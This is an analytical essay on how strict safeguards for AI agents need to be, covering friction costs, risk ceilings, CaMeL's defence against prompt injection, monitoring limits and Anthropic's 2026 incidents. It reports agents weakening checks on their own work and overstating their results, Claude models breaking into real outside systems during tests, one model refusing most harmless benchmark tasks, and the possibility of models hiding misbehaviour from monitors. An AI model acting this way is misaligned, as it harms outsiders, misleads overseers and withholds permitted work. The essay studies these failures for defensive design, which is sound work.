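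These counts are good evidence that flagrant misbehaviour was rare among those agents, but weaker evidence about how much the monitor missed. OpenAI acknowledges that it cannot yet confidently measure the false negative rate on real work. The monitor flagged everything that employees had reported separately, but employees report only what they notice. Less than 0.1% of the traffic was outside the monitor's coverage, but that could still be up to 20,000 of 20 million runs, many more than the number of alerts. A clean record also cannot rule out failures too rare to have appeared in it.

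Transluce, an AI research group, found much higher rates. It examined 8,600 real coding sessions, using one language model to judge each session and another to challenge every finding of severe misbehaviour. In the public part of the data, 1.9% of sessions contained a severe case of an agent weakening a check on its own work without permission, and 1.8% contained a severe case of an agent overstating what it had achieved. A case counted as severe if the misbehaviour was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as putting unreviewed code into live use. Almost half of the severe cases of weakened checks came from one user's sessions, so that rate was probably lower for most users.

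Transluce's rate for weakened checks is nearly 400 times OpenAI's rate of moderate alerts. Much of the gap may come from what each group counted, since an agent that falsely reports a successful test might not trigger an OpenAI alert. To get the rule's p from either rate, a designer would also need to know what share of these cases lead to a loss of a given size. Most of them probably don't lead to a large loss.

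This is a serious problem for the expected-cost rule, because a sixfold error in p can reverse the decision about the prompt in the database example. Defenders of the rule can reply that a designer who doesn't know p can still try a range of values. In that example, a perfectly reliable prompt is worth its cost only if p is above about one in six million, while a perfectly reliable one-cent check is worth it whenever p is above one in 100 million. Uncertainty about p is therefore a better argument for cheap safeguards than for expensive ones.

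### What friction costs

Anthropic's February study also suggests that people give agents less freedom than the agents could use well. In Claude Code, the median turn, or time the agent works before stopping, was about 45 seconds. The longest turns (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. This growth was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic infers that capability was not the only limit. Inside the company, success on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. The product was also improving, so these figures don't show that intervening less caused the success, and finishing more tasks doesn't show that an agent is safe.

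New users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience do so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that as users gain experience, they move from approving each step to watching and stepping in, and that laws requiring approval of every action "will create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits".

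That reading is plausible for software, which people can test before they release it. Anthropic accepts that the change may come more slowly in fields such as law or medicine, where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it. But in its API data, people appeared to be involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and only 67% on complex ones, so there was less supervision where mistakes are probably hardest to spot. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the question, since it sells the agents that a legal requirement would slow down.

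Prompts may cost more than the value of the time people spend answering them. Anthropic reports that, at business customers that adopted its automatic check, people who use the check submit about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase). If removing prompts caused the whole difference, prompts would cost $15 an hour in lost output for a developer whose time costs $60 an hour. At 30 prompts an hour, that is $0.50 per prompt, three times the earlier estimate. But the company did not assign users to the check at random, and people who choose it may already be more productive or have more suitable work. More pull requests also don't necessarily mean more useful software.

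Restricting access can make agents less capable. *SkillGuard* (2026) presents a system that blocks anything an agent's add-on has not declared in advance. Over 124 runs on harmless tasks, the success rate fell from 87.1% to 80.6%, or about eight fewer successful runs. Codex accounted for the drop, while Claude Code and Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, did as well as before. An average across products would therefore have misled a company that used only one of them.

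Some safeguards add little cost or delay. In *AgentGuard* (2026), guardrails learned from an agent's past failures cut abnormal runs by 61.4% on 100 coding tasks, while adding 2.5% to the cost and 3.9% to the running time. Even someone who thinks that agents usually behave well has little reason to reject safeguards like these.

People may also respond to friction by removing the safeguard. *Parallax* (2026), a proposal for separating an agent's reasoning from its power to act, compares overly strict checks with antivirus programs that blocked so much legitimate work that people turned them off. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 62% of users of the command-line version of its product had either used the mode that bypasses permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started in the bypass mode. The payroll company Gusto adopted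 the automatic check because constant requests were pushing its engineers towards bypassing checks altogether.

People who switch a safeguard off reduce r in the expected-cost rule. Suppose a strict check stops 95% of dangerous actions but 40% of users turn it off, while a lighter one stops 80% and 5% turn it off. If the users who turn a check off run tasks as risky as those who keep it on, the strict check prevents 57% of the harm and the lighter one 76%. This argument is weaker inside a company, where administrators can fix the settings for everyone. Employees could still move to another tool, but Anthropic's figures show people loosening settings within one product, not leaving for a less guarded one.

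Friction, such as pausing an agent so the user can check its work, can also save time. If the user checks only at the end, an early mistake can spoil every later step. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that places checks to minimise the total expected time, including the time needed to find a mistake, correct it and redo the steps after it. Of 48 participants, 81% preferred these intermediate checks to a single check at the end, and tasks took 13.54% less time with them.

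A simplified version of this trade-off shows how checks should change as agents improve. Suppose a check takes s seconds, a step takes t seconds to redo, and each step has a small chance q of going wrong. A user who checks every k steps loses about s/k + qtk/2 seconds per step, which is smallest when k = √(2s/qt). If checks take ten seconds and steps take 20 seconds to redo, the user should check every four or five steps at a 5% error rate and about every 14 steps at a 0.5% error rate. An agent that makes a tenth as many mistakes therefore needs checking about a third as often. The formula covers only mistakes that the user can redo, so it doesn't apply to actions such as deleting the only copy of a file.

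### Sunstein's case against precaution

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has made the best-known general argument against planning for the worst. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), he objects to the strong version of the precautionary principle, the idea that regulators should act against a possible harm without waiting for proof. The strong version puts the burden of proof on whoever creates the risk, and Sunstein argues that it "leads in no direction at all". Regulation and inaction both create risks, so anyone who applied the principle consistently would have to reject both. Permission prompts create risks too. If an agent finishes a fix for a security flaw at midnight and waits until morning for approval, attackers have several more hours to exploit the flaw.

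Sunstein (2005), in *The Precautionary Principle as a Basis for Decision Making*, argues that the principle seems useful only because people look at some risks and overlook others. They feel losses more strongly than missed gains, and they often react to how bad an outcome would be without asking how likely it is. Both habits could distort decisions about agents. A deleted database leads to an incident report, but nobody reports the work an agent could have done while it was waiting. Sunstein recommends balancing costs against benefits instead, which the expected-cost rule does on a small scale.

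Sunstein's criticism is strongest when the risks on both sides are of similar size. A designer who plans for the worst case can reply that waiting for approval usually takes minutes, while the harm it prevents might be enormous. Sunstein accepts that spending money to prevent a small chance of disaster can make sense. His objection also doesn't apply to milder versions of the precautionary principle. The 1992 Rio Declaration, for example, rules out using scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone measures against serious environmental damage, but only if those measures are cost-effective.

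Sunstein's later paper *Maximin* (2020) sets out when worst-case planning is justified. He calls maximin, which amounts to the minimax rule, a terrible idea for regulation in general, but describes four conditions under which it is attractive. In two of them, the worst outcomes are either fairly likely or so bad that an ordinary cost-benefit calculation already favours eliminating them. In the third, very bad outcomes are more probable than merely bad ones. In the fourth, known as Knightian uncertainty, nobody can assign probabilities at all. Sunstein's *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* names artificial intelligence as a field where this may apply.

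So Sunstein's work as a whole supports light safeguards less strongly than his earlier article suggests. When an agent edits files that have backups, designers can estimate the probabilities and losses well enough to follow his advice. His later work gives some support to planning for the worst when an agent could cause harm with no clear upper limit and nobody can say how likely that is. Even then, he warns that eliminating a danger can itself cause large losses.

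### Whether machine learning resembles computer security

The AI researchers Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose reject the comparison with computer security, on which much worst-case thinking relies. In a 2023 reply to Yudkowsky, Pope pointed out that security engineers face opponents who adapt, so a defence that blocks 99% of new attacks will soon block almost none. Training has no such opponent, so he considers a method that gives models good values 99% of the time close to a full solution. He added that machine learning models can often still work after changes that would ruin a secure system. Developers can often swap neighbouring layers of a model with little loss of performance, whereas swapping two steps of an encryption protocol usually produces nonsense.

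Belrose's *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023) adds that developers have full access to a model's internals, which nobody has to a human brain. She argues that gradient descent, the standard training method, acts directly on those internals and would almost surely weaken a secret plan to kill people, because it favours simple solutions and such a plan would not help the model score well.

She also distinguishes good intentions from resistance to manipulation, since a human assistant can be tricked while still trying to help. She thinks that making models too resistant could lead them to treat users as enemies, and cites a conversation in which Microsoft's Bing Chat called someone a potential threat.

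These arguments concern training, but safeguards have to work after training ends. Pope agrees that users attack released models and that a misaligned model would itself be an adversary. Belrose's warning about resistance applies to training, so it is not an argument against a sandbox, which leaves the model unchanged. Her argument about gradient descent is also weaker for behaviour that appears only in situations the training did not cover. For example, the Claude models that broke into outside systems in 2026 were reckless but had no secret plan for training to remove.

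A low estimate of the danger does not settle how much friction is worthwhile. Steven Byrnes's *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023) reports that Pope and Belrose, in a joint essay, put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. Byrnes is much more pessimistic, but even a 1% chance of killing eight billion people is an expected 80 million deaths, and preventing a small fraction of those would justify a great deal of friction. Someone who accepts the 1% figure and still wants light safeguards on ordinary agents would do better to argue about how much heavier safeguards would reduce the risk, since asking a developer to approve every file edit would probably do very little to prevent extinction.

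## The case for matching caution to the possible harm

The third position is to plan for the worst where an agent could cause grave or irreversible harm, and to accept ordinary mistakes elsewhere in exchange for speed. People who hold it can leave open whether models are trustworthy, but they have to judge which actions could do serious damage, and they can get that wrong.

Computer security has long counted ease of use as part of protection. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight design principles that security courses still teach (e.g. Levchenko, 2017, *CSE 127*). One of them, psychological acceptability, says that protection should be so easy to use that people routinely apply it correctly, and that it should match their own picture of what they are protecting. A prompt that shows a cryptic deletion pattern to a developer who is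 thinking "tidy up my old work" fails the second requirement.

Most of the other principles favour strictness. Least privilege, for example, is mainly meant to limit the damage from accidents and errors. Under complete mediation, the system checks every access, and designers are wary of shortcuts that reuse the result of an earlier check, such as an "always allow" button. Separation of privilege requires two keys, held by different people or programs, as with a bank's safe-deposit box. The designer should also keep the mechanism small, avoid relying on its secrecy, and minimise what users share.

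The remaining principle, fail-safe defaults, means that the system refuses access unless a rule permits it. Saltzer and Schroeder favour this because it makes mistakes easier to notice. A mistake in a list of permissions usually makes the system refuse something legitimate, and somebody soon complains, whereas a mistake in a list of prohibitions makes it allow something it shouldn't, which ordinary use may never reveal. A little friction can therefore be useful, because it exposes faulty rules. Saltzer and Schroeder regarded their principles as warnings, not absolute rules, which leaves designers free to be stricter in some places than in others.

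### A ceiling on the chance of severe harm

The third position can take the form of a rule. Let C(s) be the expected ordinary cost of a safeguard s, meaning its friction plus the minor accidents it lets through, and let P(s) be the chance of severe harm while s is in place. The designer sets a ceiling α for that chance and looks for the cheapest safeguard that stays under it:

minimise C(s) subject to P(s) ≤ α

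Here are some invented figures for a team that uses an agent for a year:

| | Ordinary cost | Chance of severe harm |
|---|---|---|
| Light checks | $10,000 | 1% |
| Moderate checks | $30,000 | 0.05% |
| Strict checks | $200,000 | 0.001% |

A ceiling of 0.1% rules out light checks, and moderate checks are the cheaper of the remaining two. A designer who cared only about minimizing the chance of severe harm would choose strict checks. The expected-cost rule also requires the size of the severe harm. If it is $1 million, light checks have the lowest total cost, at $20,000 a year compared with $30,500 for moderate checks. Moderate checks have the lowest total cost if the harm is between about $2.1 million and $347 million.

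Setting the ceiling at 0.1% therefore amounts to valuing the harm somewhere in that range without choosing an exact figure. This is convenient when nobody can quantify the harm but everybody agrees that it would be severe. The designer still has to estimate P(s), and under this rule, reducing it further below the ceiling doesn't count in a design's favour. The rule also treats all severe harms alike, so a designer who worries about both bankruptcy and deaths needs a lower ceiling for deaths.

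British safety regulation uses a principle called ALARP, or "as low as reasonably practicable". *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) reports that many industries combine it with two thresholds. A risk above the upper threshold is unacceptable. Between the two, a company has to keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit.

In the example, moving from moderate to strict checks costs another $170,000 a year and lowers the chance of severe harm by 0.049 percentage points. If the harm would cost $10 million, that reduction is worth $4,900, and the company could reasonably stop at moderate checks. If the harm would cost $300 million, the reduction is worth $147,000. An expected-cost calculation would still narrowly reject strict checks, but under ALARP the company would have to adopt them because $170,000 is not far out of proportion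 to $147,000.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* recommends ALARP for AI partly because of a problem with rating risks by probability and severity. If human extinction counts as infinitely severe, even a negligible chance of it outweighs everything else. ALARP alone doesn't solve this, since no cost is disproportionate to an infinite benefit. The company also needs a finite estimate of the severity or a ceiling on the probability.

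Few AI developers set explicit limits on risk. They mostly use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a developer has to add protections, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). Many also judge a model's risk relative to a baseline they choose, so total risk can rise unnoticed if the baselines keep shifting. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one company's framework 4% for setting a risk tolerance, because the framework left terms such as "severe harm" undefined and had no criteria for misalignment. The assessment recommends that the company state the most risk it will accept, ideally as a probability and a severity.

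Official documents have taken a similar approach. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) quotes a draft of the European Union's code of practice that asks developers to state when they would halt development or deployment because their protections were inadequate. The same work argues for preventing intolerable harms instead of responding to them, but concedes that risk estimates may give a very broad range and no clear line. If the plausible range for P(s) runs from 0.01% to 1%, designers cannot tell whether the risk is below a ceiling of 0.1%. They can rely more on limits whose effects they can work out without predicting what the model will do.

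### Limits that hold whatever the model wants

Least privilege is the oldest of these limits. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reviews several systems in which a moderate reasoning mistake could have serious effects because the agent had broad access and there were few checks on its actions. Narrow access has little downside when the task is predictable. An agent that summarises meeting notes needs to read one folder, and being unable to send money does not make its summaries worse.

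The purchasing agent scenario in the six government cyber agencies' guidance on agents illustrates the same point. An attacker took over one of the agent's tools, and two of the 1975 principles would have limited the damage. Under least privilege, the agent would have held only the rights it needed for the current purchase and lost them afterwards. Under separation of privilege, a payment above a certain size would have needed a second key, held by a person or program outside the agent's workflow. The second key adds little work if large payments are rare.

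A sandbox interrupts work mainly when an agent tries to act outside it. In an internal OpenAI count, about 93% of agent actions stayed within the sandbox and needed no review. The figure would be lower for an agent that mostly contacts other people's servers.

Undo reduces the size of the harm, not its probability. In the earlier database example, each action carried an expected loss of $1, so a prompt costing $0.17 was worthwhile. If a snapshot (an automatic copy of the whole system at one moment) reduces the loss from $1 million to $2,000 of repair work, the expected loss falls to a fifth of a cent, which is less than the prompt costs. The agent must not be able to delete the snapshots. Snapshots also cannot reverse the leak of a password or recall a message that somebody has already read.

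A fixed prohibition blocks an action no matter who requests it, so it suits actions that almost no legitimate task requires, such as an agent changing the settings of its own sandbox. It works badly for email, because harmful and legitimate requests can call for the same text. *AI safety is not a model property*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of AI Snake Oil, points out that a phishing email can look like any other email, since the malicious part is the linked web page or the attachment. A model could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write any email. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model, which lacks the context to tell good uses from bad ones.

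A reply, *ai safety is sometimes a model property*, objects that some measures do belong in the model and that blanket rules either way are unhelpful. For an agent, the two views fit together fairly well. Training can make a model less inclined to delete the wrong branches, and a limited credential can make the deletion impossible even when the training has failed.

Commercial products still offer little middle ground. Michael and Roesner tried five in mid-2026 and found that users often had to choose between frequent prompts and an automatic reviewer they could neither inspect nor control. ChatGPT's chat mode required approval for every action covered by a permission setting, and they found no way to give approval in advance. None of the 21 research prototypes they surveyed fully combined little work for the user, formally defined rules and enforcement that does not depend on a language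 model's judgement.

### How CaMeL separates instructions from data

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, is an attempt to build a strict limit into the agent itself. It protects against prompt injection by keeping the user's instructions, which it trusts, apart from the data the agent reads, which it does not. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with a user who asks an agent to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting:

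1. A "privileged" model reads the request, and nothing else, and writes a short program: fetch the last email, extract Bob's address from it, send the reminder to that address.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. It fetches the email without showing it to the privileged model.
3. A "quarantined" model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns an address.
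4. The interpreter records that the address came from the email and is therefore untrusted.
5. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks a rule. If the address is one that the user's policies already trust, the reminder goes out. Otherwise the system can ask the user.

Instructions hidden in the email cannot add a step to the program, because the model that writes the program never receives them. They might still lead the quarantined model to return a wrong address, so the interpreter also has to track where each value came from. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), the labels on each value record its sources and who may read it, and the interpreter checks them at every tool call.

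Willison, who proposed the two-model arrangement in 2023, welcomes CaMeL because its guarantees do not depend on another AI system recognising attacks. He considers a filter that catches 99% of attacks a failure, since attackers look for the ones it misses. But he is nervous about any design that makes ordinary users think about security rules, because he has struggled with such rules himself despite two decades in the field.

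CaMeL assumes the worst about the agent's inputs and is optimistic about nearly everything else. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, note that CaMeL assumes the user's request is benign, although people can be tricked into pasting in harmful text. It also relies on the privileged model to write the program honestly. If that model had bad aims, the rules on individual tool calls would be the only safeguard.

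The protection makes agents noticeably less capable. Tallam and Miller report that CaMeL completed 67% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, but the loss is hard to judge without the success rate of the same model unprotected. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) make this comparison in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* for teams in which one agent delegates work to others. They found that protecting each agent separately did not fully protect the team, so they extended the separation to the messages between agents. The table shows success on harmless tasks with and without this extended version, and how often attacks succeeded against the unprotected teams; none succeeded against the protected teams.

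| Model | Industrial tasks, without | Industrial tasks, with | Office and travel tasks, without | Office and travel tasks, with | Attacks that succeeded, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 67.9% | 69.1% | 52.6% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 79.5% | 86.6% | 66.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2% | 48.2% | 78.4% | 24.7% | 36.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9% | 50.9% | 76.3% | 26.8% | 24.6% |
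| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 64.3% | 26.8% | 27.8% | 7.2% | 2.1% |

Peters-Gill and colleagues describe the drop in task success as modest for the strongest models. It is smaller than for the other models, but Fable 5 still lost about 20 percentage points on the industrial tasks, and GPT-5.5 lost about the same on the office and travel tasks. Fable 5's low score on the office and travel tasks is partly an artefact. It refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, perhaps because it associated the benchmark with attacks. On the other 45, its success rate fell only from 91.1% to 84.4%.

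GPT-5.5 is the case where the two approaches lead to different conclusions. None of the 949 attacks on it succeeded without protection, so a designer who went by typical behaviour would see that adding protection lost about 20 points and gained nothing. A designer who assumed the worst case would reply that the benchmark contains a fixed set of attacks. Peters-Gill and colleagues give the same warning, and point to a large public competition in which attackers who adapted their methods had some success against every leading model tested.

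Most of the failures on harmless tasks occurred because the privileged model has to commit to a program before it sees any data, so it cannot add a step when the data call for one. Tallam and Miller blame many of CaMeL's failures on rules that treat all untrusted data as equally risky, and suggest relaxing the rules for low-risk actions. The tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues cast doubt on this remedy, because the agents lost much of their ability even with no such rules switched on.

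The problem is worse for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the privileged model write plans with branches for everything the screen might show. An average plan contained about 41 tool calls, compared with 5 on AgentDojo, and roughly half of its steps were fallbacks that a given run never used. These agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models on a benchmark of realistic computer tasks. Rules on individual actions are also hard to write here, because the same click can log a user in or delete their data, depending on what is under the cursor.

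CaMeL also adds delay and work. Tallam and Miller estimate that having a second model read ten emails can take more than ten seconds. An organisation with hundreds of tools also has to write and maintain a rule for each. The delay and work are easier to justify for an agent that reads strangers' emails and can make payments than for one that tidies a private folder.

### Three cases

Tallam and Miller propose sorting actions into three tiers, mainly by how reversible they are. Reading public data needs only a basic check. Changing the user's own files needs a quick confirmation if untrusted data is involved. Sending email, moving money and other irreversible or externally visible actions need the full set of checks and multi-factor approval. The table below applies similar reasoning to three cases that differ more widely.

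| | Possible harm | Reversible? | Safeguard | Friction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing a file under version control | Hours of lost work | Yes, back to the last saved version | Let edits inside the project folder run, and take a snapshot first | Almost none |
| Deleting remote branches | Weeks of colleagues' work | Only if somebody has a copy | A credential that cannot delete branches | An occasional deletion by hand |
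| Testing a pre-release model with dangerous abilities | Break-ins at other organisations, or worse | No | A sealed sandbox, checked before each test, and live monitoring that can end the test | Days of preparation, halted runs, some tests ruled out |

The first case still carries a small risk because version control does not protect work that nobody has saved to it, which is why the snapshot comes first. In the second case, the designer could instead have the server keep every deleted branch for 30 days. Someone could then fix a mistaken deletion in a few minutes, and the agent could have its ordinary credential back. Making an action reversible often takes less work than supervising it. That option does not exist in the third case, because no one can undo a break-in at another company.

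The heavy friction in the third case falls on few people. If 100 testers each lost an hour a day to strict safeguards, they would lose 100 hours a day in total. If one million developers each answered eight ten-second prompts a day, they would spend about 22,000 hours. Under the third position, a designer can therefore be very strict in the most dangerous settings and still impose much less friction overall than someone who asks every developer to approve minor actions.

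### When designers misjudge the stakes

Matching caution to the possible harm depends on sorting actions correctly. Suppose an agent without safeguards would have a 10% chance of causing severe harm in a year, and strict safeguards remove 99.9% of that risk wherever the designer applies them. Now suppose the designer misclassifies as low-stakes the actions that account for 1% of the risk, and the light safeguards on those actions remove only a fifth of that share. The remaining chance of severe harm is about 0.09%, and nearly nine-tenths of it comes from the misclassified actions. Making the strict safeguards perfect would lower the total only to 0.08%. The designer would do better to spend the effort finding the misclassified actions.

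Fail-safe defaults are a partial remedy. They treat an action as high-stakes until somebody shows that it isn't. This slows down every unfamiliar action, at least at first. It also doesn't help when the designer is confident but wrong, for example in believing that a test environment has no internet connection.

Steps that are harmless on their own can also cause harm together. Deleting an old backup is safe while the live database exists, and rows deleted from the database can be recovered while the backup exists. An agent that does both destroys the data, even though a check that looked at each step separately would have rated both as reversible. Because reversibility depends on what else has happened, a fixed list of safe actions can become wrong during a task. CaMeL tracks data from one step to the next, which helps when the danger is where information ends up, but it would not catch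 this example. Denying the agent permission to delete the backup would prevent the loss, as would a daily limit on deletions if it covered both steps.

Small chances accumulate in the same way. An agent that performs a million actions a year can stay under an annual ceiling of 0.1% only if the average chance of severe harm per action is no more than about one in a billion. The risk also adds up across organisations. If 10,000 of them each accepted a 0.1% annual chance, society should expect about ten severe incidents a year. A company that sets its own ceiling has little reason to consider this total, which is an argument for regulators to set ceilings for harms that would fall on outsiders.

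### What Anthropic tightened in August 2026

A sandbox protects people only while it is configured correctly, and every new tool, server or test is another chance to misconfigure it. Such errors last because, as Saltzer and Schroeder pointed out, normal use does not involve attempts at improper access. An unwanted opening therefore causes no trouble until someone or something uses it.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) describes the company's response after its models reached real systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic admitted that it had largely relied on "a single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment. When it reviewed recent internal tests, it found various misconfigurations that models had used, though none led to a compromise of outside systems. It found no case of a model breaking through its sandbox to reach something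 outside.

Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of pre-release models and briefly paused its own. It then added an automatic check for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. The check blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also moved its high-risk cybersecurity tests to stronger isolation and had models search that isolation for weaknesses. It paused the riskier training environments for several weeks, and some were still waiting for a manual review at the end of August.

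Organisations that test pre-release models with reduced safeguards must now commit to several practices. By default, the sandbox has no internet access and can connect only to the model, and the keys for that connection are kept outside it. Testers verify this before every evaluation. They also have the model try to escape under close supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. They confirm that each exercise has a solution, because an agent given an impossible task often looks for other ways to finish it. They phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment, which may be false.

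These practices do not apply to customers who use released models with their ordinary safeguards. Anthropic also extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal uses of its frontier agents, and began building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. The strictest new measures, such as the pauses and the stronger isolation, applied to high-risk tests and training, much as the third position recommends. But Anthropic took them only after the incidents, and it acknowledged that its earlier security work had missed evaluations, especially those run by outside organisations. The company's general approach was right, but it had put one of its most dangerous activities in too low a tier.

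### What another layer adds

Layers of safeguards, like the audits in Anthropic's bumpers plan, multiply protection only if they fail independently, which they rarely do. Suppose that each of n layers fails with probability q, and that a share β of those failures comes from a common cause that defeats every layer at once. The chance that all of them fail is then approximately

βq + ((1 − β)q)ⁿ

With q at 10%, the results are:

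| Layers | No shared failures | 10% of failures shared | 50% of failures shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00% | 1.81% | 5.25% |
| 3 | 0.10% | 1.07% | 5.01% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1.01% | 5.00% |

Even if only a tenth of failures have a common cause, four layers fail about 100 times as often as they would if all failures were independent, and the fourth layer adds almost no protection beyond the first three. Beyond two or three layers, a designer gains more from removing a common cause than from adding another check. A model that searches for gaps would push the failure rate above the table's figures, because it would look for the failures that the layers share.

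Common causes of failure are easy to overlook in agent safeguards. Two automatic checks built on the same model may misread the same command. A sandbox and a set of backups may both depend on one administrator's password. In Anthropic's practices for cybersecurity tests, the prompt states the scope of the exercise and the monitor works from the same scope, so a tester who mistakenly lists a real company's server as a legitimate target could disable both protections. The network connection would still be blocked, unless someone had used the same list to configure the block.

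## Does good behaviour so far rule out rare serious failures?

Designers who favour light safeguards can cite long records of agents behaving well, such as the tens of millions of runs that OpenAI monitored without an alert at the highest level. How far such a record justifies reducing protection depends on how rare the remaining failures need to be and whether future runs will resemble past ones.

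### The rule of three

Suppose an agent has the same chance p of a serious failure on every run, and has completed n runs without one. The chance of a record that clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. A high p would make the record an unlikely piece of luck, and statisticians by convention reject any value of p that gives it less than a 5% chance. The highest value they cannot reject is the one where

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

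For small p, the left side is close to e^(−np), and e^(−3) is about 0.05. So np is about 3, and

p ≈ 3/n

If an agent completes n independent runs without a failure, its failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, a result known as the rule of three. Ten million clean runs therefore put the rate below about 3 in ten million, which still allows for about 300 failures in the next billion runs. At 99% confidence, that limit rises to about 460 failures.

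These are upper limits, and the true number could be zero. But a clean record hardly distinguishes an agent that never fails from one that fails very rarely. Suppose a designer thinks it equally likely that an agent never fails and that it fails once in 100 million runs. The flawed agent would complete ten million runs without a failure about 90% of the time, so a clean record of that length lowers the designer's estimate that the agent is flawed from 50% to only about 47.5%. An agent that fails once in a million runs would have less than one chance in 20,000 of producing the same record, so the record would almost rule out that failure rate.

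Whether 300 failures in a billion runs is acceptable depends on what each failure costs. At $1,000 per failure, the expected loss is at most 0.03 cents per run, which is less than almost any safeguard costs. At $100 million per failure, the expected loss could be as high as $30 per run, enough to pay for half an hour of a developer's time at $60 an hour. The record is therefore good evidence for light safeguards against ordinary accidents, but not against disasters.

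Showing that an agent meets a strict limit takes a far longer record. For the earlier limit of one severe harm in a billion actions, the agent would have to complete three billion actions without a severe harm. At a million actions a year, that would take 3,000 years. A company running 3,000 such agents could collect this record in a year, but by then it would probably have replaced the model.

### What the rule assumes

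The rule treats every run as an independent test, so it overstates how much a designer learns when many of the runs are similar. Suppose the ten million runs consist of 10,000 kinds of task, each repeated 1,000 times, and the agent always behaves the same way on the same kind. The record then amounts to only 10,000 trials, and the limit rises from 3 in ten million to 3 in 10,000, which would allow up to 300,000 failures in a billion runs.

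A clean record also predicts future behaviour only if conditions stay the same. A new model, an extra tool, wider permissions or a different group of users can all change the failure rate. An old model's record is evidence about a new model only to the extent that the two are alike. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but lists as one limitation of this argument that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

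The limit also depends on what share of failures the monitor catches. If that share is d, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − dp)ⁿ, and the upper limit on the failure rate p becomes 3/(dn). If the monitor catches one failure in ten, ten million apparently clean runs would be consistent with as many as 3,000 failures in the next billion, and if it catches none, those runs would set no limit on p.

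The detection assumption is hardest to defend when a model might hide what it does. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, an essay on Anthropic's report, identifies the report's most important claim as that models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to undermine oversight deliberately. In several of its other claims, Anthropic infers that a kind of misbehaviour is rare because nobody has observed it. That inference is reasonable unless the model could have hidden the misbehaviour, in which case it is nearly worthless.

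### Seven runs in 481 million transcripts

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) is the fullest account of rare failures that a developer found in its own records. It covers the four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems during tests. Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The instructions did not state which systems the model was allowed to attack. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

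| Model | Runs | What it did to real systems | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside computers installed, then used credentials that one of them leaked to enter a security company's database | The session timed out while the model was preparing another package |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Mistook a real company for a fictional one with nearly the same name, and downloaded its user data | In the most aggressive run, which also deleted a user account, the company's system stopped responding |
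| Internal research model | 1 | Broke into an unrelated company's system after its assigned target shut down | The model recognised a real company's name and stopped |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Entered an outside machine, collected passwords and read one person's details | The model used up its budget |

The search for these incidents shows how easily a developer can miss such failures. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes the first three, which the company found by reviewing 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed the break-ins. In August, while collecting transcripts for an outside investigator, the company found a set that the review had missed, which included the fourth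 incident. It then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, which Claude then reviewed. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

The fourth incident happened in January and went unnoticed for about seven months. In March, a count of known break-ins by Anthropic's models would have been zero, even though this one had already happened.

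A developer can find a transcript and later change its mind about how to classify it. In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had treated real systems as part of the exercise. In September, it judged the behaviour misaligned and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said.

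An experiment with Mythos 5 helps to explain the change. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each result it had received during the incident, one at a time. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system, whereas the model had clearly identified real-world evidence in about 1% of its actions during the incident. The model could evidently recognise such evidence, but the course it had already taken affected how it interpreted what it saw.

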